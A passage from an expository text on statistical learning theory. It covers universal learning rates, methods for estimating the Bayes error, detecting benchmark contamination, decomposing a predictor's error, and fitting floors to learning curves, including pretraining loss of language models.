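Memorising works poorly when labels are noisy. With the usual label probabilities, a learner that stores one label for each of the four inputs has an expected error of 0.275, which is only as good as the rule t = 4. At input 2 it would often store the wrong label and then predict it.

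### Worst cases that change with the sample

Each of these bounds is for the hardest distribution at a given n, and that distribution can change with n. In the two-coin argument the bias was 1/(4√n), so each sample size had its own pair of coins. The bank faces a single distribution, which stays the same as its records grow.

For a fixed distribution, the error can fall much faster. In the four-input example with equally common inputs, ERM's main risk is picking t = 2 instead of t = 4, which happens with probability at most about e^(−0.0025n). At n = 5,000, the expected estimation error is below one in a million, while the worst-case lower bound is about 0.0018. This behaviour is described by a *universal* rate, which must hold for every distribution but whose constants may depend on the distribution.

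Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, find that ERM has three possible universal rates, depending on whether F is finite, infinite with finite VC dimension, or of infinite VC dimension. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, work out the best rate any learner can have, which depends on a different property, involving *infinite Littlestone trees*. Such a tree is a plan for choosing inputs one at a time, forever, where each choice can depend on the labels given so far. Whatever those labels are, at least one member of F must fit all of them at every step.

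Real-valued thresholds have such a tree, because there is always another number between any two. Thresholds at whole numbers have no such tree, because a single label of 1 leaves only finitely many possible. The last class in the table divides the inputs into blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and contains every rule that predicts 1 only inside one block. It shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite, but it has no such tree either, because a single label of 1 leaves finitely many rules.

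| Class | Worst-case rate | ERM, fixed distribution | Best learner, fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five threshold rules | 1/√n | exponential | exponential |
| Thresholds at whole numbers | 1/√n | faster than 1/√n | almost exponential |
| Thresholds at real numbers | 1/√n | faster than 1/√n | faster than 1/√n |
| Rules confined to one block | none | arbitrarily slow | almost exponential |

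A rate "faster than 1/√n" does not guarantee any particular faster rate, since for any such rate there is a distribution on which learning is slower at infinitely many sample sizes. If the class has a still richer kind of tree, in which the opponent labels ever larger groups of inputs at once, every learner can be arbitrarily slow.

The bank cannot work out how many loans it needs from a universal rate alone. The constants depend on D, which the bank does not know, and an exponential bound can fall slowly. In the four-input example, the bound e^(−0.0025n) is still 0.78 after 100 examples. The worst-case bound is pessimistic, but the bank can calculate it before collecting any data.

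For finite classes under the squared error, Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that *Q-aggregation* converges exponentially for each fixed distribution and also achieves the worst-case rate ln M/n. ERM has only the first property, and several averaging methods have only the second. Q-aggregation chooses weights for the members of F using the training error of their weighted average together with the members' own training errors. For countably infinite classes, Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that no learner can have both guarantees in full, and that combining the two kinds of learner, again by Q-aggregation, gives the best possible compromise.

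## Estimating the lowest error any predictor could reach

Suppose a bank's rule mispredicts 20% of loans, and the bank wants to know whether a better rule exists. It cannot find out from the finite-sample bounds, because they compare the rule's error with that of the best member of F, which may be far above the Bayes error. We could calculate the Bayes error of 0.175 in the four-input example only because we knew η.

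### Why a test set does not contain the answer

A test set lets us estimate the error of a given predictor. The Bayes error is the minimum error over all predictors, but we cannot estimate it by minimising the test error over all predictors. If no input occurs twice in the test set, a function that returns the recorded label of each input makes no mistakes, so the minimum test error is 0 whatever the distribution D is.

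More careful arithmetic on the same data does not help. Suppose the sample is 100 applications on the bank's twenty-question form, and all 1,048,576 ways of filling it in are equally likely. The chance that at least two applications are identical is about 0.5%. Suppose also that the labels come from one of two processes. In the first, a fair coin decides whether each applicant repays, so the Bayes error is ½. In the second, a fair coin was tossed once for each possible form and the results were fixed, so the form determines the label and the Bayes error is 0. Any sample with no repeated forms is equally likely under both processes, so no calculation on it can tell them apart.

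Estimating the lowest error any predictor could reach requires an assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar label probabilities, or additional data, such as several labels for the same input.

### Bounds from the errors of actual predictors

The simplest upper bound on the Bayes error is the error of a good model, since no predictor can have a lower error than the Bayes error. A Vision Transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, misclassifies 5 of the 10,000 test images (0.05%) in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that separates animals from vehicles. So few mistakes give only a rough estimate of its generalisation error, but we can be 95% confident that this error, and therefore the Bayes error, is below about 0.11%.

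The error of an existing model gives only an upper bound on the lowest error any predictor could reach. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) lists the lowest error known at the time for several datasets. For sorting Yelp reviews into five classes it was 27.8%, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the error a better model could remove.

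The nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts for each new input the label of the closest input in the sample, also gives a lower bound on the Bayes error. Let B be the Bayes error, R the rule's error when the sample is very large, and r(x) the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x).

1. In a large sample the nearest neighbour is so close that its label probability is practically the same as that of the new case.
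2. The rule errs when the two labels differ. For two independent labels with the same η, this has probability 2η(1 − η), which equals 2r(1 − r).
3. Since 1 − r is at least ½, this is at least r at every input. Averaging gives R ≥ B.
4. The function r(1 − r) is concave, so its average is at most its value at the average of r. This gives R ≤ 2B(1 − B).

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, proved these bounds and showed that they are the tightest possible. Solving the upper one for B gives

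(1 − √(1 − 2R))/2 ≤ B ≤ R.

In the four-input example, R is the average of 0.18, 0.42, 0.32 and 0.18, which is 0.275. The Bayes error must then lie between 0.165 and 0.275, and its true value is 0.175.

The formula assumes that R is the rule's error rate with an infinite sample. If the neighbours in the actual sample are too far away and the rule errs 35% of the time, the formula gives a "lower bound" of 0.226, which is above the true Bayes error. Neighbours are usually distant for photographs, since even a tiny CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Renggli and colleagues found that every estimator they tried needed a transformation of the inputs, typically by a pretrained network, before it worked on real data. The transformation brings similar cases closer together, but it may also discard information and so raise the Bayes error we are trying to measure.

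### Averaging soft labels

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the Bayes error without using the inputs or training a model. The Bayes error is the average of min(η, 1 − η), so they average this quantity over the label probabilities of n randomly drawn cases. A hospital could therefore supply its doctors' probabilities without sharing any patient records. If these *soft labels* are exactly right, the estimate is unbiased, and with 10,000 cases it is within 0.007 of the Bayes error with 95% probability.

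A soft label is usually the share of people who answer 1 when several are asked. This share is right on average, but the estimate of the lowest error, min(share, 1 − share), is too low on average because the minimum is a concave function. When the share overshoots ½ by chance, the estimate falls instead of continuing to rise.

With three annotators per input, the smaller of the two label fractions is 1/3 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. They disagree with probability 3η(1 − η), so the expected value of this fraction is η(1 − η). This is 0.09, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09 at the four inputs, so the expected estimate is 0.1375, which is below the true Bayes error of 0.175. Adding inputs doesn't reduce this bias, but adding enough annotators does. The estimate is always 0 with one annotator, and its expected value is 0.1375 with two or three and 0.159 with five. With fifty, the bias is below 0.0001.

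Ishida and colleagues also give an estimator without this bias that requires knowing which label is more probable at each input. It averages the share of annotators who chose the less probable label. In the example, this gives 0.175 on average, even with one annotator. But knowing the more probable label at every input means knowing the target hypothesis, so the estimator is the target's test error.

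How large can the bias be when the label probabilities are unknown? Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that the estimate is never too high on average, and that with m labels per input it is too low by at most the average of

min( η(1 − η)/(m|2η − 1|), √(π/(2m)) ).

The first expression is small where one label clearly dominates, and it falls like 1/m. The second falls more slowly and matters only near η = ½. In the four-input example with m = 50, the bound is 0.005.

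Someone who does not know η can still use the result, given an upper limit on the Bayes error. For CIFAR-10, Ushio and colleagues use the Vision Transformer's test error, 0.0005, as this limit. If the Bayes error is at most 0.0005, then at most 0.8% of the images can have a less probable label with a probability above 0.065, since more would push the average over the limit. Those images get the worst-case value of 0.177 and add at most 0.0014 to the bias. All the others together also add at most 0.0014. With 10,000 images and about 50 labels for each, the bound comes to 0.00276. Ushio and colleagues put the earlier bound of Ishida and colleagues at 0.557, which is uninformative because a two-label Bayes error cannot exceed ½. The earlier bound as printed by Ishida and colleagues works out at about 0.415, which is hardly more useful. The new bound is much tighter than either figure, but it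 is still more than five times the Vision Transformer's test error.

### An estimate above a model's error

The 50 labels per image come from CIFAR-10H, a set of additional annotations for the CIFAR-10 test images. Ishida and colleagues averaged min(share, 1 − share) over the images, and the estimated Bayes error was higher than the Vision Transformer's test error for all four ways they tried of grouping the ten classes into two. No predictor can do better than the Bayes error, and the estimate's bias cannot explain this result, because it makes the estimate too low.

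They first suspected that the test set had leaked into the model's development. CIFAR-10's test set contains near-copies of training images, so they measured the same model's error on a version with the near-copies replaced and on a newly collected test set. The error rose slightly on the first and a good deal on the second, which suggests some overfitting, but it stayed below the estimated floor on both.

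Ishida and colleagues attributed this to the shrinking of the photographs. The annotators of CIFAR-10H saw only the small versions and had to choose among ten classes, so the average of min(share, 1 − share) estimates the Bayes error for their labels, which is higher than the Bayes error for the original labels. To test this explanation, they drew a new test label for each image from the CIFAR-10H answers, repeated this 20 times, and scored the Vision Transformer against the new labels. Its error was then equal to the estimated floor or slightly above it.

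The agreement supports the explanation, but less strongly than it seems. If the test labels come from the same shares used in the estimate, no predictor can have an expected error below the estimate, even if the shares are wrong. The comparison can then only show how close a model is to the estimated floor. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes for which Ishida and colleagues collected new annotations, a standard network had an error of 3.85%, against an estimated floor of 3.48%.

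The mismatch also weakens the bound of 0.00276. The bound depends on an upper limit of 0.0005 for the Bayes error, but that limit was measured on the original labels. If the Bayes error for the annotators' labels were 0.01, the same formula would allow a bias of 0.014.

### Why calibrated soft labels are not enough

We could try to correct the annotators' soft labels using the original labels. A set of soft labels is *calibrated* if, among the cases with soft label c, the share of 1s is c. Ushio and colleagues show that correcting the soft labels until they are calibrated can still fail completely. Suppose half the inputs always have label 1 and half always have label 0. A soft label of 0.5 for every case is calibrated, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 0.5 when the true value is 0.

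The cause is the same as when the form left out the question that separates inputs 2 and 3. If both inputs get their average soft label of 0.45, the soft labels remain calibrated but the estimate rises to 0.275. Calibrated soft labels give the lowest error that a predictor could reach if it saw only the soft label. This is never below the true Bayes error, and it is higher when inputs with different best predictions share a soft label.

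Ishida and colleagues applied the method to the decisions of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They turned the reviewers' average scores into calibrated probabilities of acceptance, and estimated Bayes errors between 6.8% and 9.6% for 2017 to 2023. These are estimates of the lowest error possible when predicting the decision from the average score alone. A predictor that also used the text of the paper and the reviews might reach a lower error.

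Ushio and colleagues propose *isotonic calibration*, which needs a corrupted soft label and one ordinary label for each case. It sorts the cases by soft label and replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence closest to the ordinary labels in squared error. For six cases whose ordinary labels in sorted order are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the new soft labels are 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1, and the estimated Bayes error is 1/6.

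The method assumes that the corrupted soft labels rank the inputs correctly by their probability of having label 1, but the values themselves can be wrong by any amount. Suppose underconfident annotators give inputs 1 to 4 the soft labels 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. Using these directly gives an estimate of 0.35, twice the Bayes error. Because the order is right, isotonic calibration with enough data recovers the true probabilities 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, and the estimate becomes 0.175.

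Now suppose the annotators confuse inputs 2 and 3 and give soft labels of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. In order of soft label, the shares of 1s are 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9. Isotonic calibration does not allow the calibrated values to decrease, so it replaces 0.7 and 0.2 with their average, 0.45, and the estimate is 0.275 however many labels we collect. This is also the error of the best threshold rule, because if no two soft labels are equal, the isotonic estimate is the smallest training error among rules that predict 1 above some cut-off on the soft label. The method therefore estimates the lowest error in this class of rules. That is the Bayes error when the soft labels order the inputs correctly, since the class then includes a target hypothesis, but it can be higher when they do not.

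Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3). The link with threshold rules, a class of VC dimension 1, gives the faster rate 1/√n. In their simulations, the estimates were almost indistinguishable from the truth when fewer than 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order.

Shrinking photographs may not preserve their order from clearest to least clear. One picture of a deer may lose the antlers that identified it, while another that was originally less clear stays recognisable. In their later paper on balanced error and AUC, Ushio and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover corruption that depends arbitrarily on the individual case. They also find that both measures are harder to estimate when one label is rare. The bound on the estimation error for balanced error grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the rare label's share.

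### Checking an estimator when the truth is unknown

Nobody can compare an estimate with the true Bayes error on real data. Renggli and colleagues' FeeBee framework instead changes the data in a way that has a known effect on the Bayes error, then checks whether the estimate changes accordingly.

Suppose we flip each label with probability ρ, below ½. The label probability at x becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η(x). The more probable label stays the same, and the probability of the other becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). Averaging over inputs,

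new Bayes error = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × (old Bayes error).

For ρ = 0.1, the example gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.24. (Renggli and colleagues replace a label by a random one instead of flipping it. With two labels, replacing 20% of them is the same as flipping 10%.)

The Bayes error before flipping lies between 0 and u, the error of the best available model, so the Bayes error after flipping lies between ρ and ρ + (1 − 2ρ)u. This range narrows as ρ grows, to a single point at ρ = ½, where every label is a coin toss. In the table, u = 0.275, the error of the best threshold rule, and we test two bad estimators. One always returns 0.175, which is correct without noise. The other averages min(share, 1 − share) over the inputs, where share is the fraction of three annotators who chose a given label. We flip each annotator's label independently.

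| Flip rate ρ | True Bayes error | Allowed range | Always 0.175 | Three annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0 to 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.1375 |
| 0.1 | 0.240 | 0.1 to 0.320 | 0.175 | 0.1780 |
| 0.2 | 0.305 | 0.2 to 0.365 | 0.175 | 0.2095 |
| 0.3 | 0.370 | 0.3 to 0.410 | 0.175 | 0.2320 |
| 0.4 | 0.435 | 0.4 to 0.455 | 0.175 | 0.2455 |

The constant stays within the range until ρ exceeds 0.175, and the three-annotator estimate does so until ρ reaches about 0.21. The FeeBee score adds up how far an estimator falls outside the range at each noise level, so a lower score is better.

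The check depends on having a strong model, as Renggli and colleagues point out. If inputs 2 and 3 were in the wrong order, the isotonic estimate would be 0.275 without noise and exactly ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × 0.275 with noise. It would stay on the upper edge of the range at every noise level and get a perfect score, although it is wrong by 0.10. Only a model with an error below 0.275 would reveal the mistake.

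Ushio and colleagues used FeeBee, where lower scores are better, to compare ways of calibrating soft labels. Isotonic calibration scored 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on Fashion-MNIST. Beta calibration, which fits a curve with three adjustable parameters, scored 0.024 and 0.088. It also did badly in simulations where the distortion had exactly the form that the curve can undo, so using the correct formula does not guarantee a good score. All the methods scored below 0.001 on 32,829 ICLR submissions, but this means less because the allowed range was wide. The only available u was the acceptance rate, which is the error of a reviewer who rejects everything.

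In the later paper, Ushio and colleagues extend the check to the balanced error and AUC, whose optima also change in a known way under label noise. For these metrics, the result depends on the share of 1s among the injected labels, and they recommend averaging the score over several shares.

### Scores below the floor

Ushio and colleagues suggest that a model whose error is below the estimated minimum may have been trained directly on the test set. They cite *CapBencher*, a 2026 paper by Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane on building a way to detect test-set overfitting into language-model benchmarks.

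Contamination can bring a model's expected test error below the Bayes error, which is a lower bound only for predicting labels the model has not seen. If a model has memorised a fraction s of the test labels and predicts the others as well as the target hypothesis does, its expected test error in the four-input example is (1 − s) × 0.175. With s = 0.3, this is 0.1225.

A score below the estimated floor can also have innocent explanations. On a test set of 100 cases, the target hypothesis will score 0.12 or lower by luck about 9% of the time, although on 10,000 cases this practically never happens. The estimate of the floor may be too high because the soft labels are too coarse or in the wrong order. Or the floor may have been estimated for a different problem, as with CIFAR-10H, where the annotators' labels were noisier than the labels used to score the model. Before accusing anyone, we should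 check that the soft labels describe the same label-generating process as the test labels, and that the people who gave them had at least as much information about each case as the model did.

A model with an error above the floor may also have seen test labels. If its error without leaked labels would be 0.275, it can memorise 36% of the test labels before its expected error falls below the floor of 0.175. We also can't infer from the error how many labels leaked. An error of 0.1225 could come from a model that would otherwise reach the floor and saw 30% of the labels, or from one that would otherwise have an error of 0.275 and saw 55%. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) makes the same point about measures of inflated performance in general. The inflation depends on the exposed fraction, how the exposure works and how much room for improvement the benchmark leaves, so we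 can't infer the fraction from the inflation alone. Similarly, a contamination test that finds nothing is informative only if we know how much contamination it could have detected.

The formula behind FeeBee suggests a way to set a known lower bound on the error instead of estimating one. If the makers of a two-label benchmark secretly flip 10% of the test labels at random, the Bayes error for the resulting labels is at least 0.1, whatever it was before. On 10,000 questions, a model that has not seen these labels has less than one chance in two thousand of scoring an error of 0.09 or lower, so an error that low suggests that the model has seen them. This check is less reliable if many models take the test and we look only at the best score, because each model is another chance to get an error that low by luck. Like the random relabelling discussed earlier, the flipping leaves the expected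 ranking of models that have not seen the labels unchanged, but it shrinks the expected differences between their errors by a fifth.

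## Working out where a trained predictor's error comes from

With a good estimate of the floor, the bank knows how much of its 20% error no predictor could remove. The rest may come from the class of rules, the size of the sample or the training, and each of these causes has a different remedy.

### Four parts of the error

So far the estimation error has covered everything between the best-in-class hypothesis and the learned predictor, because we assumed that ERM finds the exact minimiser of the training error. Real training often ends somewhere else. In 2008 Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet therefore gave this shortfall a term of its own, the *optimisation error*. Write f* for the target, g for the best member of F, f̂ for the exact minimiser of the training error and f̃ for the predictor that training returned. Then

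er(f̃) = er(f*) + [er(g) − er(f*)] + [er(f̂) − er(g)] + [er(f̃) − er(f̂)].

The four terms are the Bayes error, the approximation error, the estimation error (now that of the exact minimiser only) and the optimisation error.

Suppose a learner in the four-input example returned the rule t = 2, with equally common inputs. The rule's error of 0.325 is the sum of the Bayes error of 0.175, the approximation error of 0.10 and a remaining 0.05. The first two do not depend on what the learner did. The remaining 0.05 is the estimation and optimisation errors together, and how much belongs to each depends on how the learner arrived at t = 2.

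| Sample | Search | ERM's choice | Estimation error | Optimisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input once, labels 0, 1, 1, 1 | Tries all five rules | t = 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Very large | Starts at t = 1 and raises t by one while the training error falls | t = 4 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Each input once, labels 0, 0, 1, 1 | The same, but stops after one step | t = 3 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

More data would help in the first row but not in the second, because the step search stops at t = 2 whenever t = 3 has a higher training error, and a larger sample makes a higher error there more certain. In the third row the optimisation error is negative, because the sample was misleading and the learner did better by not fully minimising the training error.

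Training on a surrogate also adds to the optimisation error if d is the 0-1 error. With unlimited data, logistic regression gives t = 3 in this example, and ERM gives t = 4. The resulting difference of 0.15 in 0-1 error counts as optimisation error even though the program minimised the logistic loss perfectly. Splitting the logistic loss instead would avoid this, but the bank does not care about the logistic loss.

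Bottou and Bousquet studied learners that run out of computing time before they run out of data. Such a learner may do better by roughly minimising the training error on many examples than by minimising it exactly on a few, and it gains little by pushing the optimisation error far below the estimation error.

Names for the parts of the error vary. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) splits the error into bias, variance and a term for numerically imperfect training, and calls this last term the approximation error.

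### Bias and variance are a different split

The better-known split of a learner's error is into *bias* and *variance*. It describes a learning rule over all the samples it might receive, not one trained predictor. Under the squared error, let f_S(x) be the prediction at x after training on sample S, let f̄(x) be its average over samples, and let m(x) be the conditional mean. The expected error is then

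E[var(Y | X)] + E[(f̄(X) − m(X))²] + E[variance of f_S(X) over samples].

The first term is the Bayes error, the second is the squared bias and the third is the variance. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) gives the version for estimating a single number, where the mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias.

Approximation error can be very different from bias, and estimation error from variance, even though both pairs add up to the excess error. The four-input example shows this. For predictions of 0 or 1, the squared error equals the 0-1 error, so t = 4 and t = 2 still have errors of 0.275 and 0.325. The target is now η, with a Bayes error of 0.1375. Suppose half of all samples lead the learner to t = 4 and the other half to t = 2.

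| Split of the expected excess error | First part | Second part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation + estimation | 0.1375 | 0.0250 | 0.1625 |
| Squared bias + variance | 0.0375 | 0.1250 | 0.1625 |

The average of the two rules predicts ½ at inputs 2 and 3, which no threshold rule does. The average is closer to η than either rule is, so the squared bias is much smaller than the approximation error.

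If F is the class of linear functions, the average prediction stays in F. Pythagoras's theorem then gives

squared bias = approximation error + squared distance from f̄ to the best-in-class hypothesis.

Estimation error equals variance only if the learner's average prediction is the best member of F. They differ for the Hodges–Lehmann prediction of a repayment rate, which pulls the sample average towards ½. The class contains every constant, so its approximation error is zero. But with 100 borrowers and a true rate of 0.9, the squared bias is 0.0013 and the variance is 0.0007, so nearly two thirds of the estimation error is squared bias.

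Textbooks and surveys often blur the distinction between approximation and estimation error on one hand and bias and variance on the other. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory: Models, Concepts, and Results*, write that statisticians call the estimation error the variance and the approximation error the bias. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) splits the squared error of one learned predictor into the error of the best-in-class hypothesis, labelled "Bias", and the squared distance between that hypothesis and the predictor, labelled "Variance". The split is exact if F is a linear space, or if F is convex and the best member is not on its edge. But the first part includes the Bayes error, and the second is the estimation error on one sample. A learner that ignores its data and always returns the same poor function has zero variance but a large estimation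 error.

Neal (2019) compares the bias-variance and approximation-estimation splits in a master's thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, and notes that they are not exactly the same. Gavin Brown and Riccardo Ali make the same point in the title of their 2024 paper, *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*.

### Five checks on a real predictor

The bank cannot compute any of the four parts directly. It can change one thing at a time and see how the errors respond.

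The easiest check is to compare training error with held-out error, since it needs no new training. ERM's training error is on average at most the error of the best-in-class hypothesis, so its estimation error is on average at most the gap between held-out and training error. If the bank's rule has a training error of 19% and a held-out error of 20%, more data of the same kind will probably reduce its error by about one point at most. A large gap does not imply a large estimation error. In the first row of the table of searches, the gap is 0.325 but the estimation error is only 0.05. The bound can fail if training did not reach the minimum training error. In the second row, the training and held-out errors are both about 0.325, so there is no gap, yet the learner could have reached 0.275.

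Next, the bank can train on a quarter, a half and all of its data, and score each result on the same held-out cases. If the error is still falling as the data grows, that suggests estimation error. If the error has levelled off, this procedure has stopped benefiting from more data, though another procedure might still benefit. The error can also appear to level off because the program took the same number of training steps each time, which was too few for the larger samples.

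Refitting with a larger class tests for approximation error. In the four-input example, decision trees with two tests reduce the error from 0.275 to 0.175. If the error does not fall, the added rules may be no better than the original ones. For example, adding all rules of the form "predict 1 if x < t" to the five threshold rules gives eight different rules, and the lowest error is still 0.275. The sample may also be too small for the larger class, in which case the training error falls and the held-out error rises. If the error does fall, part of the gain may come from better optimisation, because a larger class is sometimes easier to search.

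To test the optimisation, the bank can train for longer, use another method or start from other points, and compare the *training* errors. A step search that starts at t = 5 and moves down stops at t = 4, which has a lower training error on a large sample than t = 2, so the first search, which stopped at t = 2, had failed. Another sign of failure is a class that reaches a higher training error than a smaller class it contains, which exact minimisation rules out. However, a lower training error need not lower the held-out error, as the negative optimisation error in the third row showed.

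The remaining check compares the held-out error with an estimate of the Bayes error, for example from soft labels. It is the only check that can justify stopping work on reducing the error. It is misleading when the estimate reflects a different labelling process from the one that produced the held-out labels, as happened with CIFAR-10.

Suppose the bank gets these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
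| Training and held-out error | 19% and 20% |
| Held-out error with half the data | 20.3% |
| Ten new starting points | Same training error |
| Held-out error of a larger class | 16% |
| Estimated Bayes error | 14% |

The first three results imply that estimation error is small, and they give no sign of optimisation error. The result from the larger class shows that at least four of the original twenty points of error were avoidable, and most of that was probably approximation error. If the estimated floor is right, the new rule can improve by two more points.

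With 10,000 held-out cases, each measured error rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, more than the difference between 20.3% and 20%. But both rules are tested on the same cases, so only the cases where they disagree affect the difference. If they disagree on 3% of cases, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.17 points. The bank should also keep a second held-out set for the final score, since it used the first one to choose between the rules.

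None of these checks can detect that the held-out cases come from the wrong population, such as approved applicants only.

### Learning curves and their fitted floors

Instead of judging by eye whether a learning curve has flattened, people often fit a formula to it:

error after n examples = floor + c·n^(−α).

The errors at three sample sizes, each double the one before, are enough to solve for the floor. Suppose the errors are 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24 at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. The first doubling removes 0.04 and the second removes 0.02. If each further doubling also removes half as much as the one before, further doublings remove a total of 0.01 + 0.005 + … = 0.02, and the floor is 0.24 − 0.02 = 0.22.

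This calculation is very sensitive to noise. If the third error is 0.245 instead of 0.24, the fitted floor is 0.236, and if it is 0.235, the floor is 0.193. With 10,000 held-out cases, chance alone produces differences of 0.005 in the measured error. More points on the curve help, but most of the uncertainty remains if the largest sample is far from where the curve flattens.

The formula is also chosen only for convenience. If the error falls exponentially with n, as it does for ERM in the four-input example, fitting a power of n will underestimate the floor.

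Even a perfect fit estimates only the limit of one training procedure on one source of data. With equally common inputs, four procedures that receive unlimited data from the same distribution end up at four floors:

| Procedure | Predictions at inputs 1 to 4 | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label at each input | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.175 |
| ERM over the threshold rules | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.275 |
| Step search upwards from t = 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.325 |
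| Logistic regression, cut at ½ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.425 |

Only the first floor is the Bayes error, but each of the others would look just as impossible to lower to someone who had seen only that curve.

### The floor in language-model pretraining

Developers of language models rely heavily on such curves. In *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, a network learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The input is the preceding text, the label is the next token, and the error function is the log loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", in which the model is given the first three words and its log loss depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate". The average log loss over the tokens is the *log-perplexity*, and its exponential is the *perplexity*. A log-perplexity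 of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

The target under the log loss is the true conditional distribution, so the Bayes error is the *conditional entropy* of the text, the average unpredictability of the next token given what came before. In the four-input example it is 0.440. For real text nobody knows it. Letting the model read more of the preceding text can lower it but never raise it. It also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Suppose two models give the same probability to a document, with a total log loss of 700. If one divides the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises this objection to comparing the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, since Anthropic's models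 use many more tokens per word.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of its models over time in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it, and proposes log-perplexity as a basis for limits that developers would agree on. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and pointed out that log-perplexity does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. It therefore covers only part of what makes a finished model capable.

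*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All the models were scored on one fixed held-out set from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

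A floor fitted to the years before the break would very probably have been too high. The loss was nearly flat then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A curve through such points levels off just below them, but that level depended on the methods, data and computing power of those years. Like the error of any predictor, these losses give only an upper limit on the floor. The new trend cannot continue for long either, because a fall of 0.156 a year from 0.70 would reach zero in four and a half years, and code is not perfectly predictable.

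The formula also helps narrow down what happened in February. Suppose the loss is floor + c·C^(−α), where C is the effective amount of computation (better algorithms count as more of it), and C grows by a constant factor each year. The yearly fall in loss is then proportional to the remaining distance to the floor, so it should shrink over time. For the yearly fall to become 7.1 times as large while the floor, c and α stay the same, the logarithm of C's yearly growth factor must become at least 7.1 times as large. If C had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow at least about 19,000-fold a year, but if it had been growing by only 20% a year, the minimum would be about 3.7-fold.

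The second case resembles an explanation from the forum LessWrong. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed scale-up and two years of research then arrived together around March 2026. If so, OpenAI caught up with an old curve, and we can infer little about that curve's floor from the data. If the company found better methods or data, it moved to a new curve with a different floor. A chart of the losses against time cannot separate these explanations, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation.

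Other evidence suggests that curves do change with the data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of the public training recipes and text collections of 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At the largest amount of computation, the newer data helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computation, and the newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They had to compare the models by benchmark scores, because the loss on one fixed text would have depended on which collection a model had trained on. OpenAI's measure has the same problem, since a model that trains on a larger share of code will probably predict OpenAI's code better even if it has improved at nothing else.

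Some improvements help little in small runs but a great deal in large ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. A developer who extrapolates from curves fitted to small runs may therefore reject a method that would have given a lower loss at full size.

Some of the acceleration could come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the shape of the curve, and the tokenizer changed long before the break in 2026.

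Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki lists the unknown entropy floor among the weaknesses of the measure. The floor matters because Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the excess error if the entropy is 0.60, but only a fifteenth if it is 0.40.

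### Networks that can fit all their training data

The split assumes that F restricts the learner and that ERM's choice is well defined. Both assumptions fail for a network so large that it can fit any labels on its training set, because its approximation error is close to zero and many settings of its weights have zero training error. In the class of all functions on the bank's form, a sample of 10,000 different forms does not constrain the predictions for the other 1,038,576, so a function that fits the sample could predict almost all of the others correctly or almost all of them incorrectly.

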